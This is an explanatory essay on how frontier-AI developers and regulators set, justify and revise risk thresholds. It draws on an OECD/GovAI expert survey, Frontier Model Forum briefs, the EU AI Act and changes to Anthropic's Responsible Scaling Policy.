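A developer whose safeguards are not ready in time can still hold a model back. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. An earlier trigger gives a developer more time to prepare and makes such a pause less likely.

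### Who decides what is tolerable

Existing limits differ widely and are often incomplete. The $1 billion limit in California's SB 53 and OpenAI's $100 billion limit specify a severity but no probability, so a team cannot compare them directly with an expected yearly loss. Halstead and Righetti point out that threat modelling can show how risky an ability is, but not whether that risk is unacceptable.

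Aviation has a more complete limit. The US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to the OECD's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. At a workshop in early 2025, experts from aviation, nuclear power and AI discussed whether AI could have similar limits. Some doubted that it could, because AI systems are new, change constantly and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

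A numerical limit can also hide value judgements. A limit of 500 expected deaths treats a 0.5% chance of 100,000 deaths as no worse than 500 certain deaths, and many people would disagree. Such a limit also leaves out benefits. Someone who expects AI to save thousands of lives through medicine might accept a higher limit, but the people who benefit may not be the ones at risk.

The best evidence on what specialists think about setting limits comes from the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, by researchers from the OECD, GovAI and Oxford. In September and October 2024, they invited 379 experts to give their opinion on 98 statements, and 166 took part. The answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These were some of the average scores:

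| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Surveys of what experts find acceptable should be a basis for risk thresholds | 0.63 |
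| Other industries' limits should be a basis for risk thresholds | 0.61 |
| Weighing costs against benefits should be a basis for risk thresholds | 0.59 |
| The risks people accept in daily life should be a basis for risk thresholds | −0.02 |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

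The respondents were much clearer about who should set a threshold than about how to justify it. Three of the suggested justifications scored almost the same, and none had strong support. A panel of stakeholders would still have to choose among them, and its members might well disagree.

Respondents also wanted more input from academics (1.43) than from the public (0.66), and some warned that the public lacks technical knowledge. That lack of knowledge is a good reason to let specialists estimate the probability of an epidemic, but a weak one for excluding the public from deciding how many deaths to tolerate, because people can have an opinion on that without understanding virology.

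The survey shows what a group of AI policy specialists thought in 2024. Over two-thirds of those invited belonged to the OECD's own network of experts, and the researchers acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Opinions may have changed since then, as several companies and governments have gained experience with thresholds.

An elected government probably has the best claim to set the outer limit, since an epidemic would kill people who have never used the product and have no say in how the company behaves. Companies could then set stricter limits for themselves. The respondents did not share this preference. On average, they were neutral on the statement about governments and companies, which used this kind of division as its example.

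The people who set the limit should work separately from the panel that estimates the risk. An expert who knows the limit is 500 deaths may be tempted to give a figure just above or below it. The government could choose the limit before it sees the panel's estimates, and announce it only after the panel has submitted them.

The respondents also supported setting two limits, an upper one above which a risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which it needs no further reduction (0.91). Between the limits, companies would have to keep reducing the risk unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). If the lower limit in the example were 50 deaths, a model that added 100 deaths with safeguards would be legal, but its developer would still have to look for affordable ways to reduce the risk.

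### Capability thresholds or explicit risk estimates

Companies' capability thresholds tend to resemble one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief, in May 2025 the biology thresholds of the Forum's members were typically versions of the same one, which a model reaches if it significantly helps people with little expertise obtain, produce or use a biological weapon. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies two common thresholds for cyberattacks: significantly helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and being able to carry out a whole attack without human help.

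The main advantage of basing thresholds on what a model can do is simplicity. To check whether a model helps novices start an epidemic, a developer does not need to know how many people want to start one or how many would die. Outside evaluators can repeat the test, and experts who disagree about the number of deaths may still agree on what the model can do.

But these thresholds depend mostly on how companies interpret the word "significantly", and the Forum acknowledges that they have to use their own judgement. In the worked example, "significantly" means 26% of non-experts, a figure derived from an estimate of risk and a limit on deaths. Without those, one company could act at 5% and another at 50% while both followed the same wording.

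Companies also compare their models with different baselines. In the biosafety brief's list from May 2025, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and Amazon used whatever was publicly available at the time. A baseline that moves with each new model can hide a growing risk. Suppose each model adds 200 expected deaths a year more than the last. None would exceed a limit of 500, but after five models the total increase would be 1,000. The Berkeley proposal warns that comparing new models with earlier AI can make rising risk seem normal. Fixing the baseline to one year avoids this, though the Forum thinks it may become too inflexible in the long run.

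The Berkeley researchers did find some numbers in companies' frameworks. The AI company Magic used a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of productivity on important hacking tasks, but later dropped it. Such numbers are easier to check than words like "significantly", but estimating the harm from a tenfold fall in cost also requires estimating how many more attacks would follow.

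The best argument against explicit risk estimates is that they are unreliable. In the OECD and GovAI survey, respondents agreed that the lack of reliable methods makes risk thresholds hard to use (1.23). They wanted companies to examine a model further if it exceeded a risk threshold (1.49), but were neutral on whether unreliable estimates were a reason to avoid strict rules, such as a ban on releasing the model (0.00). In the worked example, the trigger ranges from 5% to never, so a company has a lot of freedom to choose the estimate it prefers.

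A capability threshold does not remove this uncertainty, because someone still has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough. It would make sense to use risk estimates to set a capability threshold, publish the calculation, and then test models against the threshold. Outsiders could then see which estimate the threshold depends on, and developers would not have to estimate deaths again for every model. Respondents gave this use of risk thresholds mild support (0.56). Private-sector respondents were less keen on the general idea of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else.

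### Outside experts in companies' and regulators' rules

The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report suggests that companies consult domain experts, run surveys and hold workshops for AI researchers and cybersecurity specialists. These methods would help with the technical steps of an attack, but not with estimating the number of gangs or the losses.

Anthropic's rules show how the role of outsiders can change. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised to seek input from external experts in relevant fields, which left it free to choose whom to ask and whether to follow their advice. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect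 in July has separate sections on how to select reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews should cover.

These reviewers assess a report that the company has already written, so they may anchor on its conclusions, as SaferAI suspected of the experts who reviewed its finished models. Anthropic could reduce this risk by asking reviewers for their own estimates of the main quantities before they read the report.

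The EU's AI Act requires companies with the riskiest general-purpose models to test for and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Outside testers can check whether a model has reached a threshold, but someone who knows about offenders and victims still has to check whether the threshold is set at the right level.

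### Reopening a threshold

A threshold can go out of date quickly. Experts had forecast that a model passing the virology test would add 1,200 expected deaths a year, more than twice the hypothetical limit, so a developer could have used the test as its trigger. But forecasters surveyed after OpenAI's o3 had passed the test did not put the risk above the original baseline.

A developer with a model ready for release has an incentive to conclude that such a trigger was too strict, even if the forecasters may have missed o3's result. It should therefore agree on rules for changing a threshold before it needs them.

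The rules should list the evidence that would lead to a review, such as a new trial, a serious incident, a change in defences, or a model that gains an ability years earlier than experts predicted. The Frontier Model Forum recommends updating threat models in response to similar evidence. Regular reviews are also useful, because a gradual change may never produce an event that leads to a review. Respondents to the OECD and GovAI survey strongly agreed that thresholds should be updated periodically (1.47).

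New evidence should change only the part of the calculation it concerns. If a trial shows that novices struggle even with AI's help, the panel can lower its estimate of the added deaths, and the trigger will rise. But the trial is no reason to raise the limit on tolerated deaths from 500 to 1,000. If someone wants to change that limit, the people who set it should decide openly.

The old threshold should stay in force during the review. A company could tighten a threshold on its own, but it should need outside approval to loosen one, because it profits from releasing more models. This rule could keep a threshold strict for longer than the evidence justifies, so the outside reviewers should have a deadline.

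Anthropic has rewritten its rules more than once. Its first policy set capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced this policy with a substantially different one in February 2026. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* describes the company's growing uncertainty about when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The new policy introduced risk reports every three to six months, which could give the company a regular occasion to review thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

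A company should not keep a threshold it cannot measure, but other people have little reason to rely on a threshold that the company can rewrite alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further changes to the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. When a company makes changes like these, it should publish the old and new estimates next to the old and new limits, so that readers can tell whether the experts changed their minds about the risk or the company decided to accept more of it.
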